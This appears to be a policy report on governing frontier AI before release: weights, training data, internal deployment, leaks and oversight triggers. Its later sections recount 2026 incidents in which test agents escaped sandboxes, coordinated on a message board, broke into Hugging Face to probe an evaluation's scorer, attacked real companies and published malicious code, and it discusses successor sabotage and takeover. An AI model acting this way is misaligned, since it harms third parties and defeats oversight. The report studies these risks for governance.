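# Governing AI models and data before release: weights, training data, research prototypes and leaks

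## What the assets are and how they can leave the developer

An AI model usually exists for weeks or months inside the organisation that builds it before anyone else can use it, and some models are never released. Until release, the developer holds the model, the data that went into it, the know-how behind it and experimental versions. Governance before release is the set of rules and practices that determine who may hold or use this material, how the developer protects it, what outsiders learn about it, and what eventually happens to it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research group Apollo Research, observes that policymakers have so far concentrated on models that reach people outside the developer. The report focuses on frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

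The central asset is the model's weights. A language model consists of a design, called its architecture, and billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

### One model from data collection to release

Companies rarely describe in full how they make a model, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, does. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document each stage of making a family of language models and publish what each stage produced. The larger model, with 32 billion weights, gives a fair idea of how much a developer accumulates in the process.

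The work started with text from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources. Cleaning left a pool of 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). From this the team drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens, repeating some of the better material. The team therefore had three datasets before training began: the raw collection, the cleaned pool and the mix. Commercial developers add material that outsiders cannot get. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model and its safety tests, lists private datasets and synthetic data from other models alongside public web pages. Anthropic also gets data by paying workers to compare the model's answers and to try to make it misbehave.

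Pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, came next and took about 45 days. During this phase, software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through training. Engineers need checkpoints to recover from crashes and to compare versions, but each one is also a model that somebody could run. The team then trained two copies in parallel on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, merged them, and briefly trained the merged model to handle long documents.

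Post-training turned this base model into one that reasons step by step. The model learned first from worked examples, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. Each step had its own dataset, and the team ran it several times with different settings. The work took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics chips, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model.

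The number of stages in a model's development depends on how a stage is defined. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, uses a workable definition from a transparency index, which counts any identifiable step that substantively changes the model. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on an open model trained with AMD chips, lists checkpoints from six such stages. A developer that keeps one copy per stage would therefore hold at least six sets of weights for a single product, and most developers save copies far more often than once per stage.

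Other assets build up alongside the weights:

- Evaluation sets, the questions and tasks that measure what a model can do. These lose their value if they find their way into training data, so the Olmo team filtered for overlap and kept some tests back until release.
- Code for filtering data, training and testing, together with the logs of each run.
- Algorithmic insights, meaning techniques or pieces of design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Ettinger and colleagues report changes that made their reinforcement learning four times faster. They published them, where a company might well have kept them secret.
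- Variants without safeguards. Anthropic makes a "helpful-only" version of its models during training, which testers can use to find out what a model is capable of when it does not refuse. Whoever copied that version would have no refusals to remove.
- Research prototypes, which are models or agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) that a developer builds for experiment or testing and does not offer to outside users. Some are small. The Olmo team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer. Others are stronger than anything on sale: the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with help from a research version of Claude, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

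Once a model works, staff start using it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes a 24-hour review, the company's first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. On 24 February 2026 staff got an early version. Outside testers, government organisations among them, also examined the model. On 7 April Anthropic published the card and announced that it would not make the model generally available, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected partners received it for defensive security work, roughly 50 of them by the count in Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*

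A developer can also shelve a model. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra because it wanted more time to meet its safety criteria, Exame reports, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 instead. A shelved model's weights, checkpoints and data remain with the developer and need the same protection as before.

To tell these files apart, a developer needs provenance, the record of where a dataset or model came from and what was done to it. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on training a 120-billion-parameter model, separates this record into three layers. Public files show which models exist, code shows how to produce them, and internal logs and saved checkpoints show what actually happened, in finer detail than code can express. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an openly documented model, also comes with published dataset versions and their licences, so outsiders can check what went into it.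 A closed company keeps the same record confidential, and a thief could use it to find everything worth stealing.

### How the assets differ

The American policy research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a study of AI security and decided to concentrate on weights. One reason was that weights are the product of the computing power, data and technique used in training, so a thief who has them can skip that work. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and the hardware to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

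RAND's other reason was that weights are easier to secure than the alternatives. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so an unauthorised copy is easier to notice or block. Many people use the model, but few need to read the weights file, and a developer can put it behind an interface that does not permit copying. By contrast, an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and many researchers and engineers have to know it. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it.

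This reasoning holds best for the largest finished models. A smaller model such as the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a memory stick. Models still in training are more exposed than finished ones because the people doing post-training have to alter the weights, so they cannot work only through an interface that prevents copying. The point about data applies much more to web text than to the private datasets and human judgements that a company has paid for. RAND went on to define five security levels for weights, but not for data or methods.

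The table below extends the comparison to research prototypes, and adds what happens after a leak.

| | Weights | Training data | Methods | Research prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Terabytes for a frontier model, gigabytes for a small one | Often trillions of tokens | A few pages or lines of code | The weights, plus tools and access permissions |
| Who needs access | Many use the model; few need the file | Data teams, and suppliers or paid workers for parts of it | Many researchers and engineers | A project team at first, much of the staff once internal use begins |
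| Can it stay in one place? | Largely, behind an interface that blocks copying | Public and purchased data cannot; data made in-house can | No, people take it with them when they leave | Yes, if the test environment is secure |
| Can the developer reverse a leak? | No, once copies exist elsewhere | No, and exposed personal details stay exposed | No | It can cut off access to a hosted prototype, but cannot recall copied weights |
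| Who is harmed? | The developer, and the public if the model has dangerous abilities | People who appear in the data, rights holders, suppliers, the developer | Mainly the developer; the public if less careful rivals advance faster | The developer, and anyone whose systems the prototype reaches |

Of the possible harms, harm to the public from leaked methods is the least obvious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 raises the concern that help with building frontier models could speed up developers who lack comparable safeguards. Anthropic says it is uncertain how severe this risk is.

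### Theft, leaks, releases and copying

A leak is any passage of an asset to people not authorised to hold it. That covers three quite different events.

In a theft, someone sets out to take the asset. Copying data out of a protected system without authorisation is called exfiltration, and either an outside hacker or an employee may do it. In an accidental leak, someone exposes the asset by mistake, for example by leaving a storage folder open to the internet or uploading the wrong file. In a deliberate unauthorised disclosure, someone with legitimate access passes the asset on or posts it publicly without the right to do so. They may want money, have a grievance or sincerely believe that the public ought to have it. Defences against break-ins do little to stop them because they already have access.

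An open-weight release differs from a leak in that the developer itself decides to publish the weights for download, with or without the code and training data. As when someone posts stolen weights online, nobody can recall the copies. *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a set of recommendations for developers from Partnership on AI, notes that after such a release the original developer effectively cannot decommission the systems that others build on the model. RAND likewise sees no further value in guarding particular copies. But a developer that plans a release can first test the model, remove personal data and choose a licence. A theft may also leave far fewer copies in circulation than an open-weight release or a leak online, because a state or competitor that has stolen a model has good reason to keep it to itself.

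Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies abilities without copying weights. Developers distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes a security problem when a rival does it without permission, which may take only ordinary access to the model. Anthropic reports that small programs called classifiers screen the use of Claude Fable 5 and trigger on distillation attempts. OpenAI broke up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and attributed it partly to people linked to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026). A model is much less exposed to distillation by rivals while only staff can query it, but outside testers and partners may also see its outputs before release.

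In a sixth kind of event, the model acts on outside systems and no asset leaves the developer. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports, citing OpenAI's statement, that two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to cheat on an evaluation. Perfect protection of the weights would not have prevented this, because the break-in did not require the weights to leave OpenAI.

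The sixth event can also turn into a leak. According to Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026), an internal OpenAI model was instructed to share the results on the company's Slack, but it spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment and then opened a public request on the code-hosting site GitHub.

### Why "not deployed" is a blurred category

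A model can be in heavy use inside its developer long before its launch. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Internal use of Mythos Preview began six weeks before its card was published.

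Internal use also differs from public use in how the developer configures the model, the privileged access the model has and the high-stakes work it does, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). An internal version may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the one customers later see. When it goes wrong, no outside users can notice and complain.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the usual definition of "internal deployment", which covers models available only inside the developer, is too narrow. It leaves out models that are already on sale but also write training code, generate data for their successors or help evaluate them. They would define internal deployment by these privileged tasks, whether or not outsiders can also use the model. Their definition is better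 at identifying models that could tamper with their successors, while the usual one identifies models that outsiders cannot examine for themselves. Laws define "deployment" in their own ways.

Outside access also comes in degrees. Partnership on AI's category of "closed development" covers both internal staff and a limited number of external testers. Mythos Preview went further, to dozens of companies, but was still not generally available. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are even harder to classify as released or unreleased, because they have the same weights. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to everyone, with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos 5, with those safeguards lifted, only to vetted partners.

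The developer is still learning about the model during the internal phase. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview found no reason to keep the model from staff, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use.

Some models may never be released. In November 2026, the news site Axios described a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, citing more than two dozen sources, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. Exame reported the same day that neither company had announced such a decision for its next generation of models.

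## Arguments for and against oversight before release

Developers' safety policies concentrate on testing a model shortly before its release. The case against relying on this appears at its shortest in METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay of January 2025 from a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do. Stix and colleagues made a similar case at length that April. So, in the same year, did Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

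1. Developers hold and use their most capable models for weeks or months before releasing them.
2. Some serious harms require only that a developer holds such a model or uses it internally.
3. A safety test just before release comes after the period in which these harms can first happen.
4. Much of the damage would fall on other people, so a developer's own interests will not lead it to take enough care.
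5. Therefore precautions, and outside checks on them, should begin before release for any model capable of such harm.

Most of the argument depends on which harms can happen without a release, and one of these is theft. METR points out that a company can end the risks of internal use by stopping the use, but weights on a server remain worth stealing after training has stopped. In a later IAPS guide, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder, but may be more valuable to the thief. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) explains that a rival that wants to catch up with the leader has to steal the newest model before its launch, not months later. A security rule that took effect only at launch would not cover that period.

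Employees can also misuse an unreleased model. METR objects to a few people deciding in secret how to use a very powerful system, and staff may have helpful-only versions of it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* gives the example of an insider using a model to pass its weights to a foreign government. METR argues from access and motive and cites no actual case, so the size of the risk is hard to judge.

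The evidence of harm from models acting on their own is better, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026. Product testing normally endangers only the people who do it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Transformer, compares the incident to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not passengers.

AI that speeds up AI research could do harm less directly. A developer that lets a model write training code or generate data gives it influence over later models, including those the public will use. Acharya and Delaney call the corruption of a later model "successor sabotage". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* makes the broader point that a company's internal choices determine which models the public eventually gets and how soon. Companies already give models a lot of this work. Transformer reports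 that Anthropic said Claude wrote over 80% of the company's code, and that OpenAI said it had increased the share of computing power devoted to writing internal code a hundredfold in six months. Sabotage would require that kind of access, but these figures are not evidence that a model has attempted it.

Developers have commercial reasons to guard against all this, but AI Frontiers doubts that those reasons are enough. Strong security is expensive and slows research. Competitors benefit from fixes to shared software without paying for them. A company that waits for a breach before investing cannot then build good security overnight.

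METR's own recommendations are fairly modest. It asks developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use as well as before release, to secure their weights before training more powerful models, to publish how they make such decisions and to protect whistleblowers. The case for legal oversight also assumes that a public body would improve on what developers do by themselves. Some people outside AI safety organisations accept that assumption. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) wants safeguards to cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases.

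### How long models stay inside the developer

A test at launch misses more the longer the developer has already been using the model. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* puts the end of GPT-4's pretraining about seven months before release, so OpenAI's six months of internal use must have begun soon after pretraining ended.

The six weeks of internal use before Claude Mythos Preview was announced are a minimum for the delay before public release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post written about four months after internal use began, notes that the public still had no access. For GPT-5, the known figure is the three weeks METR had access for testing, but Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI's own testing may have lasted longer.

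Delaney and colleagues think the internal period has shortened since GPT-4. Three models, each measured differently, are too few to establish a trend, and companies have reasons both to release sooner and to wait. According to a commentary quoted by Willison (2026), a developer recovers much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. But a company that keeps a model to itself avoids giving competitors a tool for AI research.

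Even a six-week internal period matters when designing a rule, because a developer that reports to a regulator every three months could start and finish it between two reports.

### The comparison with pathogens and nuclear technology

METR supports its conclusion by noting that society requires people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology to take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the results. It wants the same for developers of AI that could automate AI research or help build advanced bioweapons, but does not extend the comparison to ordinary models.

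The comparison between AI models and pathogens holds on the main point, that possessing either can be dangerous in itself. A pathogen can escape from a laboratory that sells nothing and infect people nearby, and a thief can grow more of a stolen sample, much as a thief can copy stolen weights. American law therefore requires laboratories to register before possessing certain dangerous pathogens.

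The comparison with dangerous pathogens and nuclear material fails when it comes to recognising the danger. A laboratory usually knows which organism is in its freezer, and regulators can list the organisms that need special care. Nobody knows for certain what a new model can do until someone tests it, and the answer may change as training goes on. Physical control also differs, especially in the nuclear case. Enriched uranium is scarce and takes large plants to produce, and inspectors can measure a stock to see whether any is missing. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so a similar check would not reveal the theft.

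*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* also compares AI with medicines. American drug companies must submit their trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing. This approach may suit AI better than either of METR's examples. Companies have to submit a protocol only when a test could hurt somebody, so the rule doesn't cover most earlier laboratory work. An equivalent rule for AI would apply from when a developer first gives a model tools that could affect the outside world. It wouldn't prevent theft, though, because a thief can take a model that has never had any tools.

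Opponents of regulation can also cite the history of nuclear power. According to AI Frontiers, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led to rules so strict that construction of new American plants stalled until 2013. It concludes that governments should introduce proportionate rules before an accident forces them into harsh ones. A sceptic could conclude instead that safety rules tend to grow once they are in place.

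### Objections and replies

Rules on unreleased models are largely rules on research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that a badly drawn boundary could discourage useful experiments. The boundary is hard to draw because a model that helps build its successor is doing research and productive work at the same time.

One reply is to regulate how developers store and use a model and leave them free to choose what they study. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), for example, proposes a compulsory waiting period during which a developer could keep training a checkpoint but could use it internally only for safety testing. Some safety researchers could still legitimately object, because a strict rule would hamper those who deliberately build misbehaving models or remove safeguards to study the results. If the rule exempted their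 work, a company could try to pass off ordinary development as safety research.

Universities and small firms would find compliance harder than large companies, which can hire people to do it. Supporters of oversight usually propose thresholds in response. AI Frontiers, for instance, proposes minimal oversight of basic models and stronger safeguards as capabilities approach human level at sensitive tasks. Few universities would come near a threshold set for frontier models. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, says that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that academics rely on corporate partnerships for access to it. However, an exemption based on size would also exempt a small laboratory with a dangerous model.

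Oversight would burden large developers too. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that regular testing on complex tasks takes considerable computing power and care. They suggest reporting results at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

A more technical objection is that nobody can reliably judge a half-trained model. A model fresh from pretraining may follow instructions poorly and fail at tasks that it could do after a little more training. A regulator who relied on tests at that stage could clear a dangerous model. METR responds that developers should forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and test it before widespread internal use at the latest.

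annawang would have developers take checkpoints throughout training and file a hash of each one, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. Staff could not put a checkpoint to ordinary use until a fixed number of days later, perhaps 10 at first and eventually 90. The wait may need to grow because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear when many copies of a model work together. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, for example, ended before the most worrying behaviour appeared.

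Models can keep changing after they are assessed, and a longer wait would not solve this problem. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day. Each adjustment looks too small to require a new assessment, but by March the system may be able to do much more. Oversight therefore has to combine early tests with checks during use.

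These tests also require people competent to run them or interpret the results. Hatheway observes that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them. The American government has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, it had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. But companies take part voluntarily, the centre has no permanent legal standing, and one director lost the job after four days.

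A regulator may not know which companies to ask for information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes a circular problem in which officials can demand information only from companies the law covers, but need that information to find out which companies it covers. Compulsory registration partly solves this by identifying the developers, but it doesn't identify the models they run internally.

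The same paper answers the objection about expertise by saying that banking, nuclear and drug regulators have acquired it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that giving outside evaluators direct access to a developer's internal systems and practices would be quicker. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein, who works for METR. He spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Such work depends on the company's consent unless evaluators have a legal right of access. Hatheway adds that a review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight. The shortage of expertise is a strong argument against supervising every laboratory that trains a model, but a much weaker one against supervising the few companies at the frontier.

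Reports to a regulator can reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that figures on internal computing power could expose a company's strategy or lead competitors to speed up their own internal work. Details of safeguards could help an attacker or a misbehaving model evade them. METR concedes that keeping a model's existence secret provides some security.

Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and sending sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. Delaney and colleagues propose putting information about defences against insiders in a confidential annex, because that information could show a malicious employee what to avoid. Limiting who sees the details reduces the risk, but anyone who receives them could still leak them.

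The security risk of oversight depends largely on what the regulator asks for, because losing a second copy of the weights is far more dangerous than losing a table of test results. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the United States Senate, would allow the Department of Energy to obtain code, training data and weights.

### How a rule aimed at launch can widen the gap

If a law requires safety tests before public release but does not restrict internal use, a developer can keep using a model in-house while it awaits approval, and the model may help to build a better one. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that such rules may cause harm by widening the gap between the models a developer has and those the public can use.

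The post is mainly about the risk of AI taking control from people, or of a small group using AI to do so. It describes a company that uses an AI internally to build a more capable successor, then releases the successor, which takes over if it is able and inclined to. The time to intervene is during the internal use, because the successor's goals depend on the AI that built it. A test just before release may come too late, even though the takeover happens after release, because the successor may by then be able to fake good behaviour in tests, and competition will push the company to release it.

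Delaying release also has drawbacks in the meantime. The public and governments know less about what AI can do, power concentrates among the few people with access, and outside safety researchers have to work with older models. The post therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. If a model can fully or almost fully automate AI research, the post says companies should preferably release it before using it for that research.

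The author concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the near term, and that public models help competitors with their own AI research, both as research tools and as sources for distillation. The author calls this acceleration plausibly the biggest disadvantage of release, but still concludes that policies that delay release may do more harm than good, while being "far from confident" about this.

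AI Frontiers presents the period before release as partly an opportunity, an "adaptation buffer" in which security firms could use a new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers get a similar one. The post responds that a release to selected partners probably misses most of the benefits of a public release.

Which side is right depends on the danger in question. A delay of several months gives software companies time to protect themselves against criminals. It does not protect against a model that is already shaping its successors inside the company that developed it, and the post is persuasive on that point. But the post's objection applies to rules that begin at launch. A waiting period like annawang's would also delay internal use, so it would not widen the gap in the same way. annawang mentions a stricter version from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which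 only models trained at least nine months earlier could assist with AI research.

### What should trigger oversight

A rule for oversight before release has to specify which models it covers and when oversight begins. Four possible triggers are the amount of computing used in training, measured capability, access to tools or the internet, and hazardous training data. These triggers could lead to different treatment of a checkpoint from a frontier training run, a small general language model at a university, and an equally small model trained on pathogen data.

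| Trigger | Frontier checkpoint | Small university model | Small model trained on pathogen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Covers it once the run passes the threshold | Leaves it out | Leaves it out, however dangerous it is |
| Measured capability | Covers it if the test brings out its abilities | Leaves it out after a cheap test | Covers it only if the test includes specialised biology |
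| Access to tools or the internet | Covers it while it works as an agent, but not in storage | Covers it if it can browse or run code | Leaves it out if it has no tools |
| Hazardous data | Depends on what the developer filtered out | Leaves it out | Covers it before training starts |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A university model with 1 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, about 17,000 times as many, and California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶. Even the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights and about 6 trillion training tokens, is below both thresholds at roughly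 1.2 × 10²⁴.

A developer can calculate this number before training begins, so a rule could require secure storage from the first checkpoint. If the rule applied only once the count passed the European threshold, a run that will end at 10²⁶ operations would be a tenth complete before the rule covered it. But the university model and the pathogen model used the same amount of compute, so no compute threshold can separate them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* suggests another simple measure, limiting the total computing power a developer can use to run a model before complying with the rules. That would restrict internal use without oversight, though it may not track risk directly either.

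Measured capability comes closer to what people fear. Under annawang's proposal, the waiting period would apply once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. An absolute minimum level of capability would keep harmless models out. The developer would first judge whether its model is covered, and would be penalised for wrongly claiming that it is not. Companies could still train models to do well or badly on the chosen tests. The choice of test matters most for the pathogen model, which might be dangerous even if it scores close to zero on general programming and mathematics.

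Access to tools is the most relevant trigger for oversight of harm that a model does by itself. Used alone, it would cover many harmless student projects, so the rule also needs a minimum level of capability. It also has to count tools inside a closed test environment. OpenAI's models were in an isolated environment when they began trying to reach Hugging Face, so a rule limited to models whose developers had granted them internet access would have missed them.

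Of the four triggers, only the one based on hazardous data would identify the pathogen model without testing it first. Regulators would have to define which biological data count, and they could not easily see what data a small laboratory trains on. A database that holds the data could at least record who downloads them. This trigger works poorly for the frontier checkpoint, because a developer can filter out such data and still produce a model with dangerous cybersecurity capabilities.

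No single trigger handles all three cases well, and different triggers suit different duties. A compute threshold can determine who must secure weights from the start of training. Capability tests can determine when staff may begin using a model, and the model's access to tools can determine when someone must monitor it. A rule on hazardous data can cover the small specialised models that a compute threshold misses. If the rule on tools applied only above a minimum level of capability, ordinary university models would fall outside all four rules.

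## Harm done by models during internal testing

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had acted on other people's computers without permission. These incidents are the best evidence that a model can harm outsiders before its release. They also make it harder to decide which models a rule should cover, because at least one of the models involved was already on sale.

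### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI measures how well its models can attack software so that it can decide which safeguards they need. One of its tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves that the attack worked. In July 2026 OpenAI gave the test to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold, and to a research prototype of similar size that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the company ran the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no direct access to the internet or to other agents.

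The first sign of trouble had come two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed both problems at about that time. On 27 June an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the message board, but the staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board. When the company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the leaders of its incident response still did not know that the message board had existed.

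Agents were communicating again by 8 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed much of what followed. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

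On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them. The next day agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. They started with control of a single worker, a process that handles users' datasets, and in under 13 hours had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 workers and obtained production credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. They copied some private data into public datasets. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and stored material in a user's account at another organisation, which OpenAI does not name.

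The agents had a reason to cheat because no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues found that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce any flag without doing the task, but their messages show that they expected the scorer to also check how they had got it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to join in, while others went ahead even though they had written in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task.

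Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, the company reported that an autonomous agent system had broken in, that it had informed law enforcement and that it did not know which model was responsible. It used an open-weight model to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe.

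On 19 July agents triggered an alert at OpenAI by attacking the company's own research systems, where they gained administrator access to a cluster. The next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July. The company had taken nine days from the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's systems to link the agents to the incident.

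The independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues focused on events from 7 to 13 July. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Their only payment was free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigation largely excluded the earlier warnings, so the public record of those comes from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI had little reason to invent such failures, though it may have left others out.

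### Other incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The runs used test environments from Irregular, which helps Anthropic evaluate its models. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

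Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

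Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is a model's tendency to act as its developer intends. This fits the early part of each run, when the model had been told it was in a simulation and so had reason to treat what it found as simulated. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after recognising that a target was real. The newest of the three models behaved best, but Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled incidents do not establish a trend.

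OpenAI's unreleased model that posted to GitHub did a different kind of harm, mostly to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model had found a way to train a small language model in fewer steps as part of a public contest, and its post in effect leaked this algorithmic insight. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record entries cite it. OpenAI withdrew the model from staff, wrote new tests based on its failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session, since a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something nobody would approve. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

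On 20 September, another OpenAI model, a research model still in training, got past its restrictions and gained limited internet access. The incident is reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news article on a later OpenAI policy statement.

The models in these cases had very different release statuses:

| Incident | Model | Release status | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, most of the attack | OpenAI research prototype | Unreleased and never intended for release | Cybersecurity test without customer safeguards |
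| Hugging Face, a smaller part | GPT-5.6 Sol | Already public | Cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards |
| OpenAI's own research cluster, 19 July | A different prototype, related to OpenAI's Astra model | Unreleased and not intended for release | Cybersecurity test without blocking classifiers |
| Company sharing the fictional target's name | Claude Opus 4.7 | In use outside Anthropic by July, possibly unreleased when the runs took place | Safety training kept, usual classifiers and monitoring absent |
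| Malicious software package | Claude Mythos 5 | Offered to vetted partners by July, possibly unreleased when the run took place | Safety training kept, usual classifiers and monitoring absent |
| Third organisation in Anthropic's review | Anthropic research model | Unreleased | Safety training kept, usual classifiers and monitoring absent |
| Post on GitHub | OpenAI long-running model | Unreleased, in limited internal use | Internal test in a sandbox |
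| Internet access on 20 September | OpenAI research model | Unreleased, still in training | Training on an isolated network |

### Research use and release status

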